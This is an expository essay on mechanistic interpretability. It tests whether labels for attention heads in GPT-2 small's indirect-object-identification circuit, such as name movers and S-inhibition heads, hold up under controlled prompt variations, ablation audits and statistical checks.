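| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | John | Mary |
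| Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired and Mary was late. Then John gave a drink to | Mary | John | Mary | Mary |
| When the pilot and the nurse went to the store, the pilot gave a drink to the | No clear choice | No clear choice | pilot | nurse |

The last column assumes that the head attends to the correct word, because "copies any token" doesn't specify where a head attends. If L9H9 raised the logit of "nurse" in the final prompt, "mover" would be a better label than "name mover". Countries and cities could serve the same purpose as pilots and nurses.

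### Crossing role with position

Name order strongly affects how GPT-2 small processes IOI prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names. L9H9 took part in both, but very different signals steered its attention in each. In a typical prompt with IO second, four earlier heads marked IO as the "second item in a parallel pair", a cue that can't work when IO comes first. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are only suggestive.

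A researcher can separate role from position by putting the giver first in half the prompts and second in the other half. Each pair of names needs four prompts, because either name can come first and either can be the giver. Each name then appears in every combination of role and position, which cancels out any general bias the model has toward "John".

Let $m_{r,p}$ be the head's average attention from END to the name with role $r$ (IO or S) in position $p$ (1 or 2), counting only the mention in the first clause. Then

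$$\text{Role} = \frac{m_{IO,1} + m_{IO,2}}{2} - \frac{m_{S,1} + m_{S,2}}{2}$$

$$\text{Position} = \frac{m_{IO,1} + m_{S,1}}{2} - \frac{m_{IO,2} + m_{S,2}}{2}$$

$$\text{Interaction} = (m_{IO,1} - m_{S,1}) - (m_{IO,2} - m_{S,2})$$

The role effect is the head's preference for IO, averaged over positions. The position effect is its preference for the first name, averaged over roles. The interaction measures how far the preference for IO depends on position. The numbers in this table are invented:

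| Head | $m_{IO,1}$ | $m_{IO,2}$ | $m_{S,1}$ | $m_{S,2}$ | Role | Position | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the researcher used only prompts with IO first, all three heads would look like name movers, with attention of at least 0.65 to IO and at most 0.20 to S. With both orders, only head A fits the label. Head B attends to the first name, whatever its role. Head C attends more to IO than to S only when IO comes first, so its average role effect of 0.25 doesn't match its effect in either order.

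Each prompt supplies one value for IO and one for S, so the interaction also equals the difference between the two orders in total attention to the two names. For head C, this total falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when IO comes second. The missing 0.50 must have gone to other words, and the researcher should find out which.

Measurements from the same prompt are not independent. Attention weights sum to one, so more attention to Mary leaves less for John. Prompts that share a template also tend to give similar results. The researcher can reduce the four prompts for each pair of names to a single role effect, and then allow for shared templates with a clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for tests whose questions come in groups:

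$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i<j} d_{c,i}\, d_{c,j}$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $n$ is the number of scores, and $d_{c,i}$ is score $i$ in template $c$ minus the mean of all scores. The sum runs over every pair of scores that share a template. The added term grows when scores from the same template deviate from the mean in the same direction. If every score within a template were identical, 1,500 pairs of names spread over 15 templates would count as only 15 observations.

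### Adding salience as a third factor

The third prompt in the earlier table mentions Mary two extra times. A matching prompt gives the extra mentions to John: "John was tired and John was late." Combining these with both name orders gives a design with three factors, and the researcher can calculate the role effect separately for each kind of prompt. Let $R_{IO}$ be the role effect when IO gets the extra mentions and $R_S$ the role effect when S gets them. Then

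$$\text{Role} = \frac{R_{IO} + R_S}{2}, \qquad \text{Salience} = \frac{R_{IO} - R_S}{2}$$

where a positive salience effect means that extra mentions attract the head. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $R_S = 0.50$ and $R_{IO} = -0.10$. The overall role effect is 0.20, which looks like modest support for "name mover". But the salience effect is −0.30, and the head prefers the wrong name whenever the text repeats the right one more often. "Copies the least repeated name" would describe it better.

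Repeating a name makes it stand out, but it also activates duplicate token heads, and the S-inhibition heads pass the result on to the name movers. A negative salience effect could therefore come from those earlier heads. To check, a researcher can make a name stand out without repeating it, for example with "a celebrity called Mary and a guest called John", and then swap the two descriptions. The researcher also needs separate evidence that the model treats the celebrity as more prominent, because otherwise a null result might only mean that the description didn't make the name stand out.

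### Matching the rest and fixing the threshold

Even one unmatched cue can make a test select the wrong head. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) searched an image model for heads that link the parts of a single object. Its example is a picture of two buses. A broad test, which a head could pass by recognising the category "bus", selected a head that responded to both buses. A test that controlled for category and distance selected a head that picked out the right bus. Another head scored 0.82 when the distances between image patches were unmatched and 0.63 when they were matched, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

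Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, recommends a control that matches the irrelevant features as closely as possible but carries no information about the property under test, and counts only the excess over that control as evidence. Eftekharizadeh planted a hint that named a wrong answer and tested whether the model used the hint when it later explained its choice. In one model, a direction in the internal activations predicted the hint very accurately, and editing the activations along that direction changed the explanation stage far more than editing along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the random direction was too weak a control. A comparable check for name movers would randomly reassign the labels "IO" and "S" and repeat the whole search for heads.

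Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as failure. For L9H9, they might require a role effect of at least 0.2 in each order and a position effect less than half as large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for such limits on the grounds that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim after it misses a numerical threshold they set beforehand. Eftekharizadeh divided the test questions into separate sets for developing the method, settling the remaining choices and running the final test, and analysed each final set only once. A failed test in that scheme means "not established". The effect could still exist, because the model might use the information at a place or in a form that the experiment didn't cover.

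The final set should contain new templates as well as new names. Franco and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, and found that the circuits grouped more by the wording of the sentence than by the order of the names. In 13 of the 15 original IOI templates, one person gives something to another, and in the other two someone says something. Sentences about teaching, blaming or visiting would therefore test the label more severely than new names in the old templates.

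### What to change and what to measure

A researcher can change the prompt or change an activation inside the model. Swapping Mary and John in the prompt shows how L9H9 responds to real text, but it also changes the output of every earlier head, so a shift in L9H9's attention may be caused by the S-inhibition heads. To isolate the effect of those heads, Wang and colleagues took their output from prompts with swapped names and inserted it into a run on the original prompt. Changing one activation in this way isolates a component, but it can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. Transplants between prompts need their own controls, such as the same-answer transplants in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026).

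The choice of measure matters as much. Attention weights test where the head reads from. To test what it writes, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of the head's output with the direction that raises a name's logit:

$$c_N = h_{END} \cdot W_U[N]$$

The formula leaves out the model's final rescaling step, so the values are not on the true logit scale. It also can't distinguish S1 from S2, because both are the word "John". A full test of "name mover" would calculate the role, position and salience effects separately for attention and $c_N$.

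The two measures can differ widely. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in four models that take both images and text, a few image tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output. Redirecting that attention changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews older experiments in which removing heavily attended words often changed little, while removing words that received little attention sometimes made a model fail completely.

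An attention test alone would give L9H9 and the negative name mover L10H7 the same label. *Attention Head Labels*, a set of online notes, accepts a label as a claim about mechanism only when researchers know what the head writes, have compared it with a matched control, and have shown that changing the head changes the behaviour the label names.

### Huang's audit of head ablation

Once the prompts are well matched, the researcher ablates the head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found several ways this step can go wrong. The experiments used GPT-2 small and a simple copying task in which the model sees four unrelated words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth.

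The most basic problem was that some existing code didn't fully remove the chosen head. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a row of 768 and multiplies the row by an output matrix, so each of the 768 resulting numbers can depend on every head. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication. Huang found code that zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, which removes a slice of the combined output and leaves most of the chosen head's contribution in place.

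The error produces no warning, but it changed the results almost completely. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty method had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, and found a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap.

Huang then compared two measures of performance, accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answer. The model completed 99.5% of the copying examples correctly but got none of the 200 addition problems right. Accuracy on addition can't fall below zero, so it can't show further damage. Near the ceiling, accuracy can show large effects but not a loss of confidence that leaves the top answer unchanged. Log-probability avoids both problems because it can change even when the top answer doesn't. The same ceiling problem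 arises in IOI, where GPT-2 small already prefers the correct name in 99.3% of prompts.

Huang used the correct ablation and log-probability to choose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and test them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets in either comparison had as large an effect as the chosen five.

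This is good evidence that the five heads matter for the copying task. To test whether they matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, against an average of 0.011 for random heads, but 7.8% of random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting a single larger run with 500 examples per task, in which the difference fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

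Huang therefore does not call the five heads in GPT-2 small copying or induction heads. Four of them are in the first two layers, and none is among the induction heads of the IOI circuit, so they may do something that most tasks need. Addition is also a poor comparison task because the model never gets sums right, so a lower score for the right sum is weak evidence of lost arithmetic. And all the ablations set outputs to zero, which can disturb the model in ways unrelated to what the head normally does.

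Huang's use of 1,000 random sets matters because a single set can be very misleading. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, showed this in a model that answers questions about images. They selected sets of 100 heads by where the heads attended, then forced those heads to attend to one part of the image. Their score compared the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the right part with its probability when they attended to a wrong part. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets did reliably better than the random ones. A researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded, by luck, that the selected heads did much better or much worse than random heads.

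Kadir and Sonntag also tested the heads by stopping them from attending to the image at all, instead of steering them. Blocking two of the selected sets this way did far more damage than blocking any of 250 random sets. So the model needed the heads in those two sets, even though steering them worked no better than steering random heads.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. Some parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The scan contained so many measurements that a few passed the statistical test by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

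A search through attention heads has the same problem. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the usual 5% level, about seven will pass even if none has the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that correcting for the number of tests is not enough. It collects cases in which interpretability methods found plausible structure in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also argues that incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements, so more data of the same kind won't always decide between them.

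Their remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the model. If $T_{obs}$ is the result for the trained model and $T_b$ the result for random copy $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{obs}\}}{B + 1}$$

Méloux and colleagues applied this to BERT, an older language model, using classifiers that read information from its activations. When the classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 20 random copies. When they identified parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer could pass at the 5% level only by beating all 20.

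To apply the test to name movers, a researcher would randomise GPT-2 small many times, choose the head with the largest role effect in each copy, and compare those heads with L9H9. Choosing the best head each time accounts for L9H9 having been picked from 144 candidates. Méloux and colleagues call this kind of test a very low bar. A trained head that always copied the first name could pass it by showing a strong and consistent pattern that no random network shows, so the researcher would still need the swapped-order prompts to detect such a head.

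## Do the labels hold when the names change position?

When the two names swap places, the label "name mover" remains fairly accurate, but "S-inhibition" is misleading. The S-inhibition heads mostly steer the model away from a position, either the first name or the second, even when that position holds the right answer. The label suggests that they steer it away from a particular person, the subject of the sentence.

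The main evidence is in an appendix to the 2022 study, where Wang and colleagues separated the token signal ("avoid John") from the position signal ("avoid the second name").

### Six sets of prompts

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both signals lead to the same answer. John is both the name to avoid and the second name, so this prompt alone can't show which signal matters. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote prompts in which the signals conflict. They took the four S-inhibition heads' output from those prompts, inserted it into a run on the original prompt, and recomputed the later layers.

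They changed the prompts in three ways:

- Replace both names with random ones. The heads then carry the right position but an irrelevant name.
- Swap the first two names. John still gives the drink, but he now comes first, so the heads carry the right name and the wrong position.
- Make Mary the giver. Both the repeated name and its position are now wrong.

Combining these changes gives six sets of prompts, including the unchanged one. The table shows an example of each. The logit difference always compares "Mary" with "John" on the original prompt, so a positive number means the model still prefers the right answer.

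| Source of the heads' output | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | Original (second) | Original (John) | 3.55 |
| Anna and Peter …, Peter gave | Original (second) | Random (Peter) | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Original (second) | Inverted (Mary) | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | Inverted (first) | Original (John) | −0.99 |
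| Peter and Anna …, Peter gave | Inverted (first) | Random (Peter) | −1.96 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Inverted (first) | Inverted (Mary) | −3.16 |

The fourth row is the contrastive test of the label. The heads still carry John's name there, so if their main effect were to suppress that name, the logit difference would be positive. Instead, the model favored John by odds of about 2.7 to 1. In the third row, the heads carry Mary's name, but the model still favored Mary, by about 6 to 1. The output followed the position signal in both rows. In the second row, where the heads carried an unrelated name, the model still kept 69% of its usual logit difference.

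The last row supports the label "name mover", because these heads copy a name even when earlier heads direct their attention to the wrong one. With both signals inverted, the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it, and the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally prefers the right one.

### Where 2.31 and 0.99 come from

Wang and colleagues summarised the six results in one formula:

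$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

$S_{pos}$ is 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it is inverted. $S_{tok}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one.

Inverting the position signal changes $S_{pos}$ by 2, so its coefficient is half the resulting change in the logit difference. There are three pairs of rows with the same token signal:

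$$\frac{3.55 + 0.99}{2} = 2.27, \qquad \frac{2.45 + 1.96}{2} = 2.205, \qquad \frac{1.77 + 3.16}{2} = 2.465$$

Their average is 2.31. For the token signal, the calculation compares the original and inverted names within each position:

$$\frac{3.55 - 1.77}{2} = 0.89, \qquad \frac{-0.99 + 3.16}{2} = 1.085$$

These average 0.99, so position has a bit more than twice the effect of the name.

The formula fits well, and Wang and colleagues put its mean error at 7% of the normal logit difference. But all six predictions are too low. For the first row, for example, the formula predicts 3.30 instead of 3.55, and for the fourth, −1.32 instead of −0.99. On average, the model favours the right name by 0.28 more than the formula predicts. The rest of the model is still processing the original prompt, which may explain the extra support for "Mary".

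Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on a larger dataset with 43 templates and 166 first names. They got coefficients of 2.005 for position and 0.768 for the name, with a constant of 0.048. They mistakenly say that making the other person the giver inverts only the token signal. In their example, the repeated name changes from Nick, who comes first, to John, who comes second, so both signals change. The mistake probably didn't affect the fit, because mislabelling the 2022 results in this way would give a position coefficient close to zero.

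They also tried to assign each signal to particular heads. The best match they report assigns the position signal to L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6, and the token (name) signal to L8H10. This only weakly supports giving the heads separate labels, because L7H9 alone matched the token signal as well as L8H10 did, and even the best set of whole heads for position had a typical error of about 1.6 logits. Mueller and colleagues matched both signals more closely by picking out directions within the heads' output, so a single head may carry some of each.

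### Which kind of position?

The position of a name such as John could mean its distance from the start of the text, the distance between its two mentions, or whether it is the first or second of the two names. Wang and colleagues tested the first meaning by taking the S-inhibition heads' output from prompts with longer openings, which moved both mentions of John later in the text but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference hardly changed, going from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on how far John is from the start.

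They expected it to depend mostly on the distance between the two mentions. But the longer openings changed neither that distance nor the order of the names, so this test couldn't separate their effects.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers look at the texts that activate a direction and guess what it represents. Kissane and colleagues removed the directions in layer 5 one at a time, and three of them clearly mattered for IOI. All three were active on repeated words that had appeared earlier right before or after "and".

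This suggested that the signal records which side of "and" John was on. To test the idea without the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from altered prompts. They measured how much of the logit difference remained, with 0% defined as the result of setting that output to zero.

| Change to the prompt | Same side of "and"? | Logit difference kept |
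|---|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start, extra text between the two mentions | Yes | 93% |
| "And" becomes "alongside" | No "and" | 43% |

The first result counts strongly against distance, because the extra text changed the distance and did little harm. The second shows that the word "and" matters, although Kissane and colleagues tried only one replacement. "Alongside" is an unusual way to join two names and could have disturbed these layers for other reasons. Some of the information may also not depend on "and", since 43% survived. Testing "with" and "as well as" would help settle this.

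The 2022 study couldn't have discovered the role of "and", because all 15 of its templates use that word to join the names.

### Induction heads as a source of position

The S-inhibition heads hardly attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Wang and colleagues traced this information to the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering only the position information from these heads did nearly as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names did very little.

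These heads therefore supply very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads probably get the name directly from the second "John", where they attend most and where the residual stream begins as that word's embedding.

Induction heads usually continue a repeated phrase, but in this circuit they supply a position. The two functions may be closely related. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first one. That word is "went" if John was the second name, or "and" if he was the first. An ordinary induction head would therefore produce a different output for each order, and later heads could use the difference as a position signal. This explanation would fit with the importance of "and", but it still needs a direct test.

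Induction heads also differ from one another in ways the label doesn't capture. Kissane and colleagues compared L5H5, which is in the IOI circuit, with L5H1, which isn't. They used random text in which one or more words repeated and measured how much each head attended to the word that should come next. When only one word repeated, L5H5 scored about 0.7 and L5H1 less than 0.3. With two or more, L5H1 rose above 0.7. In an IOI prompt, usually only the name repeats, which may be why L5H5 matters there and L5H1 doesn't.

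### A position signal without a name

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested the position signal with no name in it. They split the OV matrix of each S-inhibition head into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. In each head, one or two components matched the QK matrix of the name mover L9H9 much better than the others did. These components seemed to be the channel through which the S-inhibition head influences the name mover.

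They then replaced the entire output of L8H10 with a multiple of one such direction. Because this vector came from the model's weights rather than a prompt, it couldn't carry the name "John" or "Mary". On 200 prompts, half in each name order, scaling the vector one way moved L9H9's attention off the first name, and scaling it the other way moved it off the second. Other components and random heads did not have this effect.

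This is good evidence that the heads can steer by position alone. The effect on the model's answers was less complete. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal between matched prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5% on average, making the two names about equally likely, and the model switched to the wrong name in 35% of cases.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a stronger effect a little later in the model. They searched the residual stream after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads writing their output and the name movers using it, for one direction that would make the model act as if the names were in the other order. The S-inhibition heads write along the direction they found. Swapping the value along it reversed the model's preference on average and changed its answer in 74.8% of cases.

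The same search also produced a false result. In the layer 8 MLP, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although replacing the whole MLP activation didn't reduce it at all. The direction combined two parts. One part differed between the two name orders but had no influence on later layers. The other could influence the name movers but was normally almost the same for both orders. Swapping the value along this direction used the difference in the first part to change the second, which created an effect the model doesn't normally have.

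To check for this illusion, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of each direction that later components can't use. The effect of the MLP direction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect of the residual stream direction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so this direction probably reflects how the model works.

### More than two positions

If the S-inhibition heads carry information about position, they might also help the model choose from a longer list. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one in a different order. The model has to name the missing object. GPT-2 small got 64% right with three objects and did worse as the lists grew.

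For this task, they set three components of the S-inhibition heads to many combinations of values and recorded where L9H9 attended. Different ranges of values made it attend to different places in the list, such as the first object or the last. This pattern began to break down when the list had around nine or ten objects.

When the researchers chose values that matched the position of the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The experiment shows that these components can select an item by its place in a list, which makes "position pointer" a better description of them than "S-inhibition". It doesn't show that the model can find the right position by itself, because the researchers had to know that position to choose the values.

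More recently, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the model's weights into small components and concludes that L8H6 writes "name/pronoun suppression", which then affects where the name mover L9H6 attends. Its worked example doesn't establish that this is the token signal, as its wording suggests, because Mary comes first and John second, so "avoid John" and "avoid the second name" lead to the same prediction. Running the analysis again with the names swapped would show whether the components follow John or his position.

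### Letter movers

Position also matters for a related group of heads. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. They made up 800 phrases that the model was unlikely to have seen, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)". Four heads, which they called letter movers, were mainly responsible for the completions. These heads attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it.

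The four include L9H9, the name mover, and L10H10, a backup name mover. Each now has a second label, "letter mover", from the other task. "Mover" describes what the heads do in both tasks, while "name" and "letter" describe what the researchers gave them to copy.

To predict the first letter of an acronym, a head has to find the first word without help from earlier letters. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each token's residual stream at the start. To learn how the head finds the word, García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position embeddings of the first and third words, and the letter movers' attention hardly changed.

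They then tried a less obvious source, the attention that many heads put on a special token at the start of the text. A head can attend only to the current word and earlier ones. Near the beginning there are few words to attend to, so the start token tends to get a large share of the attention. That share tends to shrink as the number of earlier words grows, so its size roughly indicates how far into the text a word is.

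Swapping these shares between the first and third words changed where the letter mover L8H11 attended. When the position codes were swapped too, it attended to the third word instead of the first. The effect was much weaker for the second and third letters, probably because the letters already written help the model identify which word comes next. Swaps between adjacent words also had little effect, so this source of position information seems imprecise.

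L9H9 therefore seems to depend on different kinds of position in the two tasks. For names, the best-supported cue is whether a person appeared before or after "and". For the first letter of an acronym, it is roughly how far a word is from the start. The labels "name mover" and "letter mover" don't describe how the head finds what it copies.

### What remains unexplained

Attention depends on a match between a query and a key, so a signal to avoid the second name works only if the keys at "Mary" and "John" differ in some way that reflects their positions. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the queries, because the key at an early name can't contain information about a later repetition. That key can contain information about the name's own position, but it is still unclear how the model puts it there. Kissane and colleagues also leave the QK circuits largely unexplained.

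The two signals also explain the model's average behaviour much better than its mistakes. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in just under 1% of IOI prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the original 26-head circuit makes the same mistakes when all other heads output only their averages. The circuit matched the full model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The gap remained when the researchers compared right and wrong answers that the model had preferred by similar margins, so close calls don't fully explain it.

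Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the missing heads at particular word positions, making 63 additions in all. On a new set of 26,000 prompts, this raised the share of mistakes that were reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and hardly affected the correct answers. In one example, the restored heads changed the queries of both the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". What these heads attend to therefore also depends on parts of the model outside the published circuit.

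## Do the labels hold when a name is repeated or made more salient?

When a name is mentioned extra times, the label "name mover" mostly holds, but "S-inhibition" fits less well. When both names are repeated, at least one S-inhibition head attends to both, so it steers GPT-2 small away from the right answer as well as the wrong one. Repetition is the only kind of salience that researchers have directly tested on these heads.

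### Four kinds of salience

A name can stand out because the text repeats it, because it came up recently, because it is rare, or because of its grammatical role in the sentence.

| Kind of salience | Example | Evidence on the IOI heads |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An extra sentence mentions Mary | Direct tests in GPT-2 small |
| Recency | Mary is the last name before the blank | Varied only along with repetition |
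| Rarity | An unusual name replaces "Mary" | No direct test |
| Syntactic prominence | Mary becomes the subject of the sentence | No direct test |

The effect of a name's rarity is hard to test because unusual names often take several tokens, so a rare name often differs from "Mary" in length as well as frequency.

These gaps matter because the second "John" in an IOI prompt is the repeated name, the most recent name and the subject of the final clause. A head that attends to it could be responding to any of these properties. An extra sentence about Mary separates repetition from the other two, but John is still the most recent name and the subject. To separate these two, a researcher could write "John, who had phoned Mary earlier, gave a drink to", which makes Mary the most recent name and keeps John as the subject. The matched control would mention Mary just as often, but before John's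 second mention.

### One extra sentence

Wang and colleagues ran the first test of repetition in their 2022 study. They reasoned that if the model finds the right name by detecting duplicates, duplicating that name should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary was tired", before the clause in which John gives the drink. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

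| Inserted sentence | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Prompts where "John" scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| About John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Mentioning Mary again made the results worse. The extra length alone didn't cause this, since adding the sentence about John slightly improved the results. If repeating a name simply made the name movers attend to it more, the extra mention should have made the model more likely to predict "Mary".

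The formula for separating role from salience also works on logit differences. Averaging the last two rows gives a role effect of 2.44 in favour of the right name. Half the difference between them gives a salience effect of −1.21, so extra mentions make the model favour a name less, and this effect is about half the size of the role effect. Both effects are measured on the whole model's output, so they don't show which heads are responsible.

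The three-step algorithm is also incomplete. When both names are repeated, its rule of dropping any name that occurs more than once leaves no name to output, yet the model still preferred Mary in more than three-quarters of the prompts. The position signal doesn't obviously explain this preference, because both positions hold a repeated name.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They left this for later work because none of the prompts they analyzed repeated both names. They also conceded that someone could have found these difficult prompts without knowing anything about the circuit.

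### When the circuit does better than the model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both the full model and the 26-head circuit on its own with two kinds of prompt, generating 200 of each. DoubleIO prompts add one sentence about Mary ("Mary was happy"). TripleIO prompts add another ("Mary sat on a bench"), so Mary's name occurs three times and John's twice.

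| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

Each extra mention of Mary lowered the full model's odds in her favour, to about 8 to 1 on DoubleIO prompts and 3.4 to 1 on TripleIO prompts. The drop for one extra mention was smaller than the one Wang and colleagues measured, so its size probably depends on the prompt's wording.

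The circuit's performance hardly changed, and on TripleIO prompts it did more than twice as well as the model it was supposed to explain. This is a failure of the explanation, because an accurate account of the model should get worse where the model gets worse.

Nainani and colleagues traced the gap to the way researchers isolate a circuit, and called the effect S2 Hacking. It arises in five steps:

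1. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace the output of everything outside it with averages.
2. The circuit includes each head only at particular words. The duplicate token and induction heads belong to it at S2, the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts.
3. In a DoubleIO prompt, these heads also respond at the second "Mary". That position is outside the circuit, so the averages erase their response.
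4. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive the information that John's name repeats, but not that Mary's does. They steer the name movers away from John only.
5. The name movers attend to Mary and copy her name.

The ablation procedure thus removes the evidence that confuses the full model. The problem doesn't appear with the original IOI prompts, because the only repeated name in them is the wrong answer.

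Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing connections. On DoubleIO prompts, adding ten paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, which is 77% of the full model's value. On TripleIO prompts, adding twenty paths lowered it from 3.174 to 0.974, which is 79% of the full model's value. As their explanation predicts, the added paths made the circuit worse at the task but brought it closer to the full model.

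### Which heads respond to both names?

Nainani and colleagues compared how much each head attended to the second mention of "John" and the second mention of "Mary". In the full model, the S-inhibition head L8H6 attended to both about equally, but in the isolated circuit it attended to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

L8H6's behaviour in the full model fits "attends to repeated names" better than "inhibits the subject", because Mary isn't the subject of the final clause and steering the name movers away from her makes the answer worse. Path patching gives causal evidence for this reading. Information that the S-inhibition heads picked up at the second "John" helped the model choose Mary, while information from the second "Mary" had the opposite effect.

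The other S-inhibition heads behaved differently. L7H3 and L7H9 attended mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, and L8H10 also favoured it. These heads may be why the model still usually gets these prompts right. "Attends to repeated names" is therefore a poor label for L7H3 and L7H9. "Attends to the subject" would fit them, but so would "attends to the latest name", since John is both.

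All three duplicate token heads responded about equally to both repeated names in the full model, as their label predicts. Among the induction heads, L5H5 and L5H9 also responded about equally to the two names, but L6H9 responded much more strongly to John and L5H8 responded more strongly to Mary.

The model also did better on DoubleIO prompts when Mary came first, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that the previous token head L2H2 contributes to this. At the word after a name, L2H2 attended back to that name much more if it was the first of the two. L4H11, the other previous token head, showed no such difference. The label "previous token head" is accurate for L2H2 but leaves out this bias toward the first name, which may help the model choose between two repeated names.

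When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits using the original method, they found the same 26 heads for both kinds of prompt. They conclude that the heads keep their functions and that the circuit adapts by taking input from more words. But a head can be in both circuits without doing the same job in each. Their evidence that attention stays the same comes mostly from the isolated circuit, where most heads' attention changed by about 0.05 or less. Attention changed more in the full model, especially for the name movers.

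That larger change doesn't count against "name mover", because the label means that these heads copy the name they attend to, not that they always attend to the right one. For the S-inhibition heads, the conclusion holds only if we describe their function more broadly. Nainani and colleagues accept this and rename them "Inhibition heads", since they can inhibit either name.

*Weights Read and Write Features* includes a useful check for components that seem to respond to repeated names. The check uses prompts that mix first names with common nouns and repeat both, then calculates

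$$\Delta = (\bar{e}_{\text{name, repeated}} - \bar{e}_{\text{name, first}}) - (\bar{e}_{\text{word, repeated}} - \bar{e}_{\text{word, first}})$$

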